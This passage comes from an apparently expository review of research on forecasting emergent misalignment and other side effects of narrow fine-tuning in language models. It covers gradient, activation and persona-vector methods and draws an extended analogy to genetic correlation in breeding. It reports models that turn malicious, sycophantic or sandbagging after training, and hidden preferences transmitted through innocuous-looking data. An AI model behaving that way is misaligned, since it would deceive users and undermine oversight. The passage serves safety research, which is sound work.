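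where *C* depends on the model's initial error and on how steeply its outputs respond to the weights. With the penalty, the distance can never exceed *C*/λ. Without it, the limit is *Ct*, which grows for as long as training continues. They also bound the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and those of its linear approximation. A stronger penalty tightens this bound, but too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task well.

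The paper's title is more general than its result, at least for forecasting side effects. The theorems show that a penalty can keep fine-tuning nearly linear, but they don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that Malladi and colleagues found nearly linear behavior under certain conditions, where meaningful prompts were critical, but not in every case. The bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation still grows with training time, and the proofs assume a squared-error loss instead of the usual one for language models. The bound also covers only the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples, whereas emergent misalignment appears on other prompts, so a model could stay close to linear on code but not on questions about marriage.

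### The first step on insecure code

Nadaf tested the first-order forecast on emergent misalignment as part of his July 2026 study of persona directions. He needed a measure of misalignment with a usable gradient. The share of bad answers would not do, because the original model gave none in 400 attempts at the standard questions, and a rate of exactly zero says nothing about which way the model is leaning. He therefore used his log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers. For question *i* and dataset *D* he computed

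$$R_i[D] = \nabla M_i(\theta_0) \cdot u_D, \qquad u_D = -\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L_D(\theta_0)\right)$$

where $M_i$ is the margin, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $u_D$ the direction of Adam's first step, calculated from 64 training examples. A positive value means that the first step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one.

He compared the insecure code of Betley and colleagues with the same code framed as material for a class. The first step on the insecure version raised the margin more than the first step on the class version in 69% of 75 groups of related test questions, and the average difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. So the framing of the request affects even the first update, when the model has learned almost nothing. But the difference is only about 7% of the effect the two datasets share, and their values correlate at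 0.99 across the question groups.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on each dataset and measured the margins again at six points, up to step 375. The first-step values, which can be calculated without any training, correlated with the later changes at 0.77 to 0.80, so they accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between question groups.

The correlation compares question groups under the same training, so it shows that the first step can identify which questions will shift most, not which dataset will make a model misaligned. Because the values for the two datasets are almost interchangeable, a forecast from the educational code would presumably have worked nearly as well for the insecure code. Nadaf says the forecast mostly captures how easily each group's margin moves under either kind of training, and the educational code also raised the margins on average. Some of the correlation may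 even come from answer length, because the margin adds up log-probabilities over every word fragment, so longer answers tend to have both larger gradients and larger changes. Zhang and colleagues made a comparable forecast without gradients, finding that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

When Nadaf compared different kinds of data, the ranking was wrong. To do this he used the cosine between each first step and the gradient of the margin, which removes differences in scale:

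| Direction of the step | Cosine with the misalignment margin |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with its link to the requests destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random direction | 0.0000029 |

A cosine of 0.02 is large in a space with billions of dimensions, and every direction that came from real text scored thousands of times higher than the random one. But harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, so anyone using this number as an alarm would have stopped the harmless training first. Nadaf does not establish what the shared effect consists of. Chat data may change the answers more in general because they resemble the test questions more than code does, but that would not explain why the scrambled code scored highest.

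Nadaf also applied the same measure to the full weight changes of the three published models trained on bad advice, which are misaligned. The cosines were five to seven times smaller than for a single training step on insecure code, and smaller than for a step on harmless chat. A large value at the first step is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to end up misaligned.

The forecast also did not hold for the fine-tuned models' written answers, as the educational code led to slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure code did. The predicted difference may have been too small to show up. It is only about 2 nats, based on the relationship Nadaf fitted between first-step values and later changes. The original model's margins average −79 nats and vary widely, so a 2-nat shift would rarely change which answer the model gives.

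Geneticists have the same problem with diseases that a person either has or does not have. They often assume that each person has a continuous underlying liability and that the disease appears only above a threshold. The liability of a whole population can then shift with hardly any change in the number of cases. A similar threshold could explain why the judged answers showed no difference. It would not explain why the order was reversed, but the reversal may be chance.

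The timing of the changes raises another doubt. The relationship between first-step values and actual changes was almost as steep at step 20 as at step 375. If every step had kept pushing the margins in the original direction, the relationship would have become much steeper. Either the model had learned most of what it would learn from the data by step 20, or the later steps changed it in other ways. Nadaf says the first-order picture describes how training begins, not where it ends.

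The method seems most useful for comparing versions of the same dataset, where the large shared effect cancels out. Nadaf added a line to the training prompts that made the bad behavior expected, and so weaker evidence about the speaker. This reduced the first step's effect on the margin, while a scrambled line of the same length had about a tenth as much influence. He did not finish training the models to check the prediction. A fairer test of the method might use the characters that Hahm and colleagues planted in their models, such as Ducky, because the researchers already know which two habits are linked and can check whether the gradients reveal the link.

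### Gradients before and after the model changes

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for the same link one training example at a time. They collected misaligned answers from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They computed a compressed gradient for each answer and for each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples, using only the last four blocks of the network. They scored each code example by its gradient's average similarity to those of the misaligned answers. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

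| Model | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the Mistral model, the gradients connect insecure code with misaligned answers quite strongly, but only once the model is misaligned. Before that, the scores are slightly worse than chance. This is direct evidence that the gradient table can change a great deal during fine-tuning, which is a problem for forecasting because a forecast has to use the table from before fine-tuning.

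The results after training also need some caution, because by then the model has learned the insecure examples and not the secure ones. This could change their gradients for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Running the same comparison on a model fine-tuned on secure code would help to rule this out. The scores also depend on the model that computes them. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen model to score code against the Mistral model's misaligned answers, the probability that insecure code scored higher than secure code fell to 0.247.

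These findings do not necessarily contradict Nadaf's. He averaged the gradients of 64 examples and compared two framings of the same code, while Reddy and colleagues scored examples individually and compared insecure code with secure code. A small shift in an average can easily be undetectable in single examples. Still, both studies suggest that a model's gradients before narrow fine-tuning contain at most a faint signal of emergent misalignment.

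Gradients have been better at predicting a different side effect, in which fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model easier to "jailbreak", or trick into complying with dangerous requests. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

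Reddy and colleagues used the idea in reverse. They took Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. A small Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on the data supplied the gradients. They then trained three other models on what was left and attacked them with automatically optimized strings of text:

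| Model trained | All the data | 20% removed by an AI judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded. Filtering the data by the judge model's scores for unsafe content hardly helped. Many of the examples that the gradient method removed look innocent, such as arithmetic told as a story or failed attempts to run a piece of code, though Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown these features to be the cause. When the gradient method removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, the Llama model's success rate went back up to 39%.

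This is a real forecast of side effects because the researchers computed the gradients first, used them to change the training data, and then measured the finished models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the forecast works better here because the link is more direct. Complying with a harmless request is similar to complying with a harmful one, so the two plausibly share gradients in almost any model. The link between insecure code and praise for dictators seems to depend much more on the particular model and how far its training has gone.

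## Forecasting broad change from training data

Before publishing the insecure-code result, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers whether they could predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pre-registered survey and reports that the experts failed to predict the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who directs Truthful AI, more modestly called it "a little survey" of people who didn't know there was a surprising result. He also said he knew of no theory that had predicted this kind of generalization.

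Some readers thought afterwards that they would have predicted the result. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who found it fairly straightforward that a model trained to undermine human interests in one domain would do so in others. Evans replied by pointing to the survey.

This small survey about one result suggests that intuition about the data wasn't enough to predict the effect, though it can't show that the effect was unpredictable in principle. Researchers now know that emergent misalignment can happen, and developers want to know whether a particular dataset will cause it in a particular model. Several groups have built methods to predict this, based on very different assumptions about what connects one behavior to another.

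### A benchmark of forecasts

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 forecasting questions about how likely it is that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a given failure mode. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

To determine which failure modes actually emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them multiple-choice tests. Each failure mode has 200 questions with four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one sycophancy question, for example, a user proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer praises their instinct. Each model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. A failure mode counts as having emerged if the increase in misaligned answers is statistically significant and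 exceeds τ, the threshold for harmless drift.

Ten of the datasets each teach one failure mode in one subject, such as sycophancy in business advice or sandbagging (deliberately poor work) in coding. The team kept only bad examples that an AI monitor did not flag as unsafe, so the data look fairly harmless. Six other datasets consist of harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of training data, and most of these 16 have bad examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

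The main score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Reddy and colleagues also used to compare insecure with secure code. Here it is the probability that the forecaster gives a higher rating to a random case in which the failure mode emerged than to a random case in which it did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues computed it on 426 cases, using the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which they had used to build their forecaster.

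| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own change | 0.448 |
| Leading AI models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| Three leading models that also see how weaker models changed on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| The forecaster that Chen and colleagues built | 0.801 |

The prompts for the directly prompted models included 100 training examples, sample test questions, the target's starting rates and the rule for "emerged". Adding more examples did not help. The models' own training data probably also included papers on emergent misalignment, so exposure to research on the effect doesn't seem to be enough to predict it.

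### Four signals

The best forecaster splits the job into parts. First, an "auditor" (GPT-5 with tools for sampling and searching) reads roughly 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any patterns that could corrupt a model. A second AI model then reads the report and some of the examples, and rates from 0 to 100 how coherently and deliberately the data push toward a given failure mode. It does this five times, and the average is the coherence score *c* for that failure mode. The forecaster combines four signals:

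- the base rate *r*, which is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
- the coherence score *c*
- the spillover score *s*, which is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode
- the target model's starting rate $p_0$, which is how often it picks the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

The spillover score comes from the idea that a bad persona drives emergent misalignment. If so, a strong push toward any bad behavior should raise the others too, whatever the subject. A logistic regression fitted to 2,336 earlier cases turns the signals into a probability:

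$$P(\text{emerged}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = -1.97 + 0.96\,r + 2.40\,s - 0.50\,c - 0.19\,p_0$$

The forecast uses each signal's distance from its average, in standard deviations. With every signal at its average, the forecast is about 12%. It rises to 48% if spillover and coherence are both one standard deviation above average. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, the forecast rises to 71%.

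Coherence and spillover are so highly correlated (0.97) that a regression can give one of them an almost arbitrary sign. The negative weight on coherence is therefore not good evidence that data aimed at a failure mode make it less likely. The AUROC is about the same without coherence (0.802) as in a comparable fit with all four signals (0.797).

GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model at the time, ranked the cases nearly as well (0.785) when Chen and colleagues put the same four signals in its prompt, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. Always forecasting 22%, the share of test cases that emerged, would have scored about 0.173.

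How much the forecaster gains from reading the data depends on the decision. Suppose a developer wants to know which of several datasets is most likely to make a model deceptive. The base rate for deception is the same for all of them, so on its own it gives an AUROC within that failure mode of 0.500. Adding the model's starting rate raises the AUROC to 0.700, and adding ratings of the data raises it to about 0.800. If the developer instead has one dataset and wants to know which failure modes it will cause, the forecaster scores 0.841 without reading the dataset, and reading it adds almost nothing. So the ratings seem to measure how harmful a dataset is overall, while the record of earlier runs helps predict which behaviors will change.

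The forecaster also knows little about the particular model, and a forecast based on the data alone would be the same for every model. Chen and colleagues attributed 8% of the variation in outcomes to failure modes, 33% to datasets and 19% to models. The remaining 40% depended on the combination of model and dataset, although that figure includes noise. Geneticists have a similar difficulty with epistasis, where a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the genome. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only two of 12 open models became consistently misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Both were from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and severity correlated with model size at 0.67.

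The 0.801 also warrants caution. The 426 cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of one public collection, and the only bad behaviors in the test data are sycophancy and sandbagging. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. None of the 32 datasets is the insecure code that started the field, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the method would have caught that case.

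### Forecasting a degree of pleiotropy

Chen and colleagues also counted the failure modes that emerged after fine-tuning on each dataset, and this count had a correlation of 0.79 with the spillover score. In genetic terms, the count is a degree of pleiotropy, because it measures how many traits on a fixed list one change moves past a threshold. This equivalence is an inference from comparing the two fields, but if it holds, this correlation may be the closest anyone has come to forecasting how pleiotropic a fine-tuning run will be.

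A correlation of 0.79 means the score accounts for about 62% of the variation in the count. Some of this must come from telling harmful datasets from harmless ones, which is the easy part of the task, so the correlation among the harmful datasets alone would be more informative. The count also includes the failure mode that a dataset was built to teach. A geneticist would call that the direct response to selection and leave it out when counting side effects.

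The spillover score measures only a dataset's strongest push, so it is also a little surprising that it predicts breadth. The persona account may explain this. A more mundane explanation is that stronger changes cross more thresholds, as seems to happen with yeast deletions. A test to separate the two could compare datasets that raise their intended failure mode by the same amount and check whether the spillover score still predicts how many other failure modes emerge.

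Even a perfect forecast of how many behaviors change would not identify which ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall misalignment rates can have markedly different behavior profiles, and that one behavior can shift substantially even when the overall rate is low.

### From multiple choice to conversation

Chen and colleagues use multiple-choice tests as a proxy for open-ended behavior, but a model that picks the worst of four answers won't necessarily write such an answer unprompted. They checked the proxy by using the forecasts to clean up training data.

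An AI classifier, guided by the forecasts, removed 244 of 1,000 conversations taken from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed content moderation. On the multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining 756 became slightly less misaligned than models trained on all 1,000, but removing conversations at random sometimes worked better. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average increase in misaligned answers was 2.05 percentage points with all 1,000 conversations, 0.92 after the classifier's removals, and 4.08 after removing 244 at random. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding increases were 1.28, 1.17, and 0.73.

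The team also tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model holds conversations of up to 30 turns with the model under test and a judge rates how concerning its behavior was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones, and the difference between the last two is indistinguishable from zero. UltraChat contains little misalignment to remove, so this isn't a very demanding test of the forecasts. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another, though this was again measured on the multiple-choice tests.

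Any method that rates content also has trouble with properties of the data unrelated to meaning, such as response length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, response length explained most of the apparently instant recovery. When the lengths were equalized and the meaning preserved, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A rater judging how corrupting the content is would probably have scored both versions of the data the same.

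### Adding a dataset to the activations

Data2Behavior, from February 2026, uses the model itself instead of an outside reader. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, are a different group from the OpenAI team that studied persona features. They run each training example through the model before any fine-tuning and record the activations at the example's last word fragment. Averaging these over the *n* examples gives one list of numbers for each layer *l*. They then put test questions to the same model while adding a multiple α of that average to its activations:

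$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

The forecast is the share of answers that show the unwanted behavior. Forecasting doesn't change the model's weights. For Qwen3-14B, it took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

Most of their tests use subliminal learning. A model with instructions to love pandas, for instance, writes answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request to continue a list of numbers. After filtering out anything recognizable, the researchers fine-tune another model on the answers and ask for its favorite animal. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in such data. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that name the target:

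| Hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are impressive, given that the data look meaningless. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction, but its size is far off. The same happened with pandas in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where the forecast was 23.2% and the result was 63.4%.

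The method clearly failed for New York City, and the control data help explain why. Fine-tuning on comparable data without the hidden preference also reduced New York to 0.8% of answers, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. The biased data did leave a slightly stronger preference for the city than the control data did. The method may be detecting something real about a dataset's content while missing changes that fine-tuning causes regardless of content, which also affect the developer's model.

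The choice of α makes even the successful predictions hard to judge. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as their prediction. In their appendix, they describe this as using the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. Because they didn't fix a value before seeing the outputs, the reported accuracy is probably better than a developer could expect on a new dataset. If "best" means the highest rate, the procedure also can't predict a decline, because the range includes α = 0, which gives the unchanged model's rate.

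Another check is to subtract the average, which should have the opposite effect to adding it. Wang and colleagues report both results for a set of harmless instructions that discuss safety topics, measured by how often attack prompts get unsafe answers. Adding twice the average raised the rate from 40.75% to 47.25%, but subtracting twice the average also raised it, to 48.00%. Some of the predicted rise may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific to the data, although random directions lowered the rate to 35.68%.

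The method also barely distinguishes secure from insecure code. It predicted unsafe answers to 45.05% of attacks after training on secure code and 44.85% after insecure code. The actual rates were 47.85% and 45.40%. The method correctly predicted that both kinds of code would make the model easier to attack, though secure code had a slightly worse effect. This is not really a test of emergent misalignment, because attack prompts measure compliance with harmful requests, not volunteered malice. Still, a forecaster of emergent misalignment would most need to get the comparison between secure and insecure code right, and the predicted gap of 0.2 points is too small to guide a choice between two datasets.

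### Persona vectors

One weakness of Data2Behavior is that an average activation reflects everything the examples share, including that they are ordinary text in a certain format. Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had already used a more selective measure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and then to avoid it. Subtracting the average activation of the second set of answers from that of the first gives the model's direction for the trait, called a persona vector *v*.

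To forecast the effect of a dataset, they take each training prompt *x* with its answer *y* and have the original model write its own answer *y*′. They then compare the two answers along the vector:

$$\Delta P = \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(h(x,y) - h(x,y')\right)\cdot v\right]$$

where *h* is the average activation over an answer and *v* has length 1. Anything that the training answers share with the model's normal answers cancels out. A large positive value means that, by the model's own representation, the data are more evil or more sycophantic than what it would have written anyway. In two small open models, this difference correlated strongly with how much of the trait the models showed after fine-tuning.

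The method assumes that the relevant direction exists before the narrow training starts, which is well supported. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form early in pretraining, and that vectors from those early versions of a model still steer the finished one. It is less clear that fine-tuning will move a model along the vector extracted beforehand. Drake and Eberstadt found that different bad datasets moved a model in mostly different directions, so a dataset that moves it along some other bad direction could look harmless on this test. A developer also has to name the trait in advance, and before 2025 few developers would have thought to check whether programming exercises could make a model evil.

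Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data instead of a list of traits. They study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. They group the answers by topic, then check which of the model's internal features the labels favor or disfavor in each group. They keep only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. The output is a ranked list of hypotheses about what a model will learn from the data. It also shows whether the labels reward a concept only in sensible contexts or nearly everywhere, which is close to the question of whether a change will stay local.

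### Predicting which questions go wrong

The forecast that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026 concerns single test questions, and it uses activations that they recorded before narrow fine-tuning. For each test question *i* they took the activation $a_i$ that the question alone produces, without any answer, and measured how strongly it points along each of 150 random directions $d_j$:

$$x_{ij} = (a_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

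They then predicted the alignment scores of the fine-tuned model's answers from these 150 numbers, using the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. They tested this on 320 questions about harm and 1,414 ordinary user questions. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Activations from the model after its first stage of training worked as well as those from the later, instruction-tuned version.

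However, fitting the regression requires scored answers from a model that has already gone through the bad training. The regression can predict how that model will answer new questions, but not whether a new dataset is dangerous. It could still save some testing, because a developer who has scored a few hundred answers could use it to pick out the questions most likely to get bad answers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the misaligned models tended to give worse answers to questions on which the original pretrained model scored badly, with an average correlation of about 0.3. The training data must matter too, because different bad datasets worsen the answers to different questions.

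### What the methods assume is shared

The spillover score makes the simplest assumption, that all 16 failure modes depend on one general tendency. A strong push toward any of them raises that tendency, and the failure modes that then emerge are mostly the ones that emerge easily. Persona vectors allow for several tendencies, each with its own direction. Data2Behavior assumes that reading a dataset and learning from it have similar effects on a model, without naming any tendency. That assumption failed badly for New York City. The first-step gradient forecast uses shared weights to link narrow training to broader changes. Zhang and colleagues assume the least, only that questions the model represents in similar ways will get similar answers after fine-tuning.

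*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on these assumptions, though it involved no fine-tuning. The researchers steered three open models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67 behaviors. Steering toward one behavior changed roughly 22 to 33 others on average, but the number varied widely. In one model, steering toward taking initiative changed 36 others, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

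A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. This seems to favor a shared mechanism, but the pattern had little to do with good or bad character, so a strong common factor in a model's behavior is not necessarily the one that matters for misalignment. When Ong and colleagues removed the pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged. The relationship between safety-related behaviors and the other effects also varied across model families.

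Their results also cast doubt on forecasts based on similarity. Similarity is symmetric, so such a forecast must predict that A's effect on B has the same sign as B's effect on A. The G matrix and the table of gradient inner products are both symmetric in this way. But in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity of two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Fine-tuning may behave differently from steering, but the symmetry needs checking before anyone relies on it.

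Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by modeling how a push to the network's activations affects later layers. They used ordinary text to learn how activations in one layer relate to those a few layers later, and trained a simple probe to recognize each behavior there. They could then calculate how a push would change the later activations and which behaviors that change would resemble. For the side effects they flagged as large, they predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time.

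The size of a side effect, by contrast, depended mainly on the behavior they measured, not the one they steered. This fits the other forecasts well. Chen and colleagues could predict, without reading a dataset, which failure modes it would cause, and Nadaf's gradients mostly captured how easily any training changes a model's behavior on each group of questions. Some behaviors seem to change easily whatever the cause. A forecaster can do well by learning which ones these are, without knowing whether any two behaviors share a mechanism. A harder test would be to predict the exceptions, such as a dataset that greatly increases a rare failure mode while leaving the common ones unchanged.

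Models that people have fine-tuned for their own purposes would be a good place to look for such exceptions. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 of them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and measured how each one's responses to 13 categories of harmful request differed from those of the model it started from. They used the results to train adapters that make a fine-tuned model describe its own changes, a method that detects changes after fine-tuning rather than predicting them. Where the training data are also public, researchers could use the same measurements to test forecasts of unintended side effects.

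## When a behavior can be changed alone

Breeders and developers can try to prevent a correlated response. Pigeon breeders who want longer beaks can also select against larger feet, and a developer can penalize a model for changing anything outside the narrow task. How much of the intended change is still possible depends on how closely the two traits are tied together, which geneticists can measure.

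### Holding the second trait still

Hansen and Houle define the conditional evolvability of a trait *y* as its response to one unit of selection when a set of other traits *x* has to stay constant:

$$c(y \mid x) = G_y - G_{yx}\,G_x^{-1}\,G_{xy}$$

Here $G_y$ is the heritable variance of *y*, $G_x$ is the matrix of variances and covariances among the other traits, *x*, and $G_{yx}$ and $G_{xy}$ hold the covariances between *y* and *x*. The formula subtracts the variance in *y* that is predictable from *x*. Selection can act on the remaining variance to change *y* without changing *x*.

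In the breeder's example, with two traits of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.8, selection raised the first trait by 1. If the second trait has to stay where it is, the first can rise by only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. To achieve this, the breeder selects against the second trait with strength 0.8:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

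In nature, stabilizing selection can have the same effect by favoring individuals near a trait's current average. Conditional evolvability is the expected response once stabilizing selection on *x* balances the selection on *y*.

Hansen and Houle call the share of the response that remains the trait's autonomy. For two traits with genetic correlation *r*, it is 1 − *r*²:

| Correlation | Response that remains | Time needed for the same change |
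|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 1.04 times as long |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times |
| 1 | 0% | never |

A correlation between two traits slows a narrow change in one of them but prevents it only if the correlation is perfect. Several moderate correlations can together have the same effect as a perfect one. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with each of four traits that are uncorrelated with each other, its autonomy is 1 − 4 × 0.5² = 0. Someone who checked each pair separately would expect 75% of the response to remain, and would not notice that the trait can't change at all while the other four stay fixed.

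Fruit fly wings show that changing one trait alone can be slow but still possible. Hansen and Houle calculated how readily selection could give *Drosophila melanogaster* the wing shape of each of seven related species, while allowing no other change in shape along the way. The autonomy ranged from 0.08 to 0.44, so this constraint would remove most of the response to selection. But the flies had heritable variation in all 20 measurable dimensions of wing shape, so selection could still change the shape in any direction within them. At a fixed strength of selection, the changes would take between about 3,400 and 9,900 generations, which is a short time compared with the more than 50 million years that these species have been diverging.

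The same arithmetic applies to a step of gradient descent. In the model with two weights, the gradient of behavior 1 was $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and that of behavior 2 was $g_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. To raise behavior 1 alone, we remove the part of $g_1$ that lies along $g_2$:

$$g_1 - (g_1 \cdot g_2)\,g_2 = (1, 0) - 0.8\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, -0.48)$$

A step in this direction changes behavior 2 by 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0 and makes 0.36 times the original progress on behavior 1. With more behaviors to hold fixed, the formula for conditional evolvability applies, with the table of gradient inner products *K* in place of *G*.

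The corrected step is also shorter, with a length of 0.6 instead of 1. If a developer lengthened it to 1 again, it would make 0.6 of the original progress on behavior 1. Changing behavior 1 by a given amount while keeping behavior 2 the same therefore requires moving the weights about 1.7 times as far. If fine-tuning works roughly like this, a narrow solution should exist but require a larger change to the weights than a broad one.

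### Butterfly eyespots

The wings of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* have a row of eyespots, each with a white center surrounded by a black ring and a gold one. When breeders select on the size or color of a single eyespot, all the others change with it. But Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported in 2002 that they could change the sizes of two forewing eyespots independently, by selecting for one to grow and the other to shrink. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared that experiment with a similar one on color, meaning the proportions of black and gold in an eyespot.

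Both experiments ran for 10 generations and started from the same laboratory stock. The researchers selected two eyespots in the same direction in some lines, for example both larger or both blacker, and in opposite directions in others. Each line had a replicate, and in each generation the researchers bred from the 35 to 40 most extreme females. The table gives the results. Each rate is the response per unit of accumulated selection, averaged over both eyespots and all lines of the same kind.

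| | Size | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation between the two eyespots | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Change after selection in the same direction (standard deviations) | 4 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| Rate of response, same direction | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Rate of response, opposite directions | 0.31 | 0.02 |

Eyespot size evolved about as easily in opposite directions as in the same direction, producing pairs of large and small eyespots absent from the starting population. Eyespot color hardly responded to selection in opposite directions, and no new combinations appeared. Allen and colleagues had expected size and color to respond in broadly similar ways, based on the correlations.

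Allen and colleagues prefer a developmental explanation. A group of cells at the center of each eyespot produces a chemical signal, and the strength of the signal largely determines the eyespot's size. Each center works more or less independently. The colors depend on how much signal the surrounding cells need before they make black or gold pigment, and this threshold seems to be set for a large region of the wing at once. To check this, they pierced the developing wing where no eyespot normally forms, which makes one appear. The new eyespot was more gold in the lines they had bred for gold eyespots than in the lines they had bred for black ones. Selection on eyespot color had evidently also changed how wing tissue outside the selected eyespots responds to the signal.

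Other explanations are possible, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. Natural selection may have acted differently on size and color in the past, or the stock may by chance have contained a rare variant that separates sizes and none that separates colors. The two experiments also used eyespots on different wings, although selecting for opposite sizes on the forewing also separated the sizes of the two hindwing eyespots. The genetic correlations are uncertain too. The one for color has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be about 0.9. The heritable variance available for changing two such traits in opposite directions is proportional to 1 − *r*, which would then be 0.1 instead of 0.32. The correlations may therefore have seemed to predict poorly partly because they were measured imprecisely.

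If the developmental explanation is right, two pairs of traits can have similar correlations even though one pair is much easier to separate than the other. For a language model, knowing that two behaviors tend to change together would then not be enough to predict whether one can be changed alone. That would also depend on whether they share a single setting, like the pigment threshold, or have separate settings that usually change together. The persona directions seem more like the threshold, but this is a guess based on the comparison, and the narrow behavior may also have settings of its own.

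### Fly wings after selection stopped

In many animals, the proportions of body parts change with size in a very regular way. In fruit flies, larger wings have a longer vein L2 relative to their size, and this relationship is nearly the same in 111 species of the fruit fly family. Geir Bolstad and colleagues tried to change it by breeding, in an experiment with 58,046 flies. Among females of the original population, a 10% larger wing had a 10.9% longer vein. After 26 generations, the 10.9% had become 14.2% in the lines bred for a steeper relationship and 7.8% in the lines bred for a shallower one. Both values are near the edges of the range among the 111 species.

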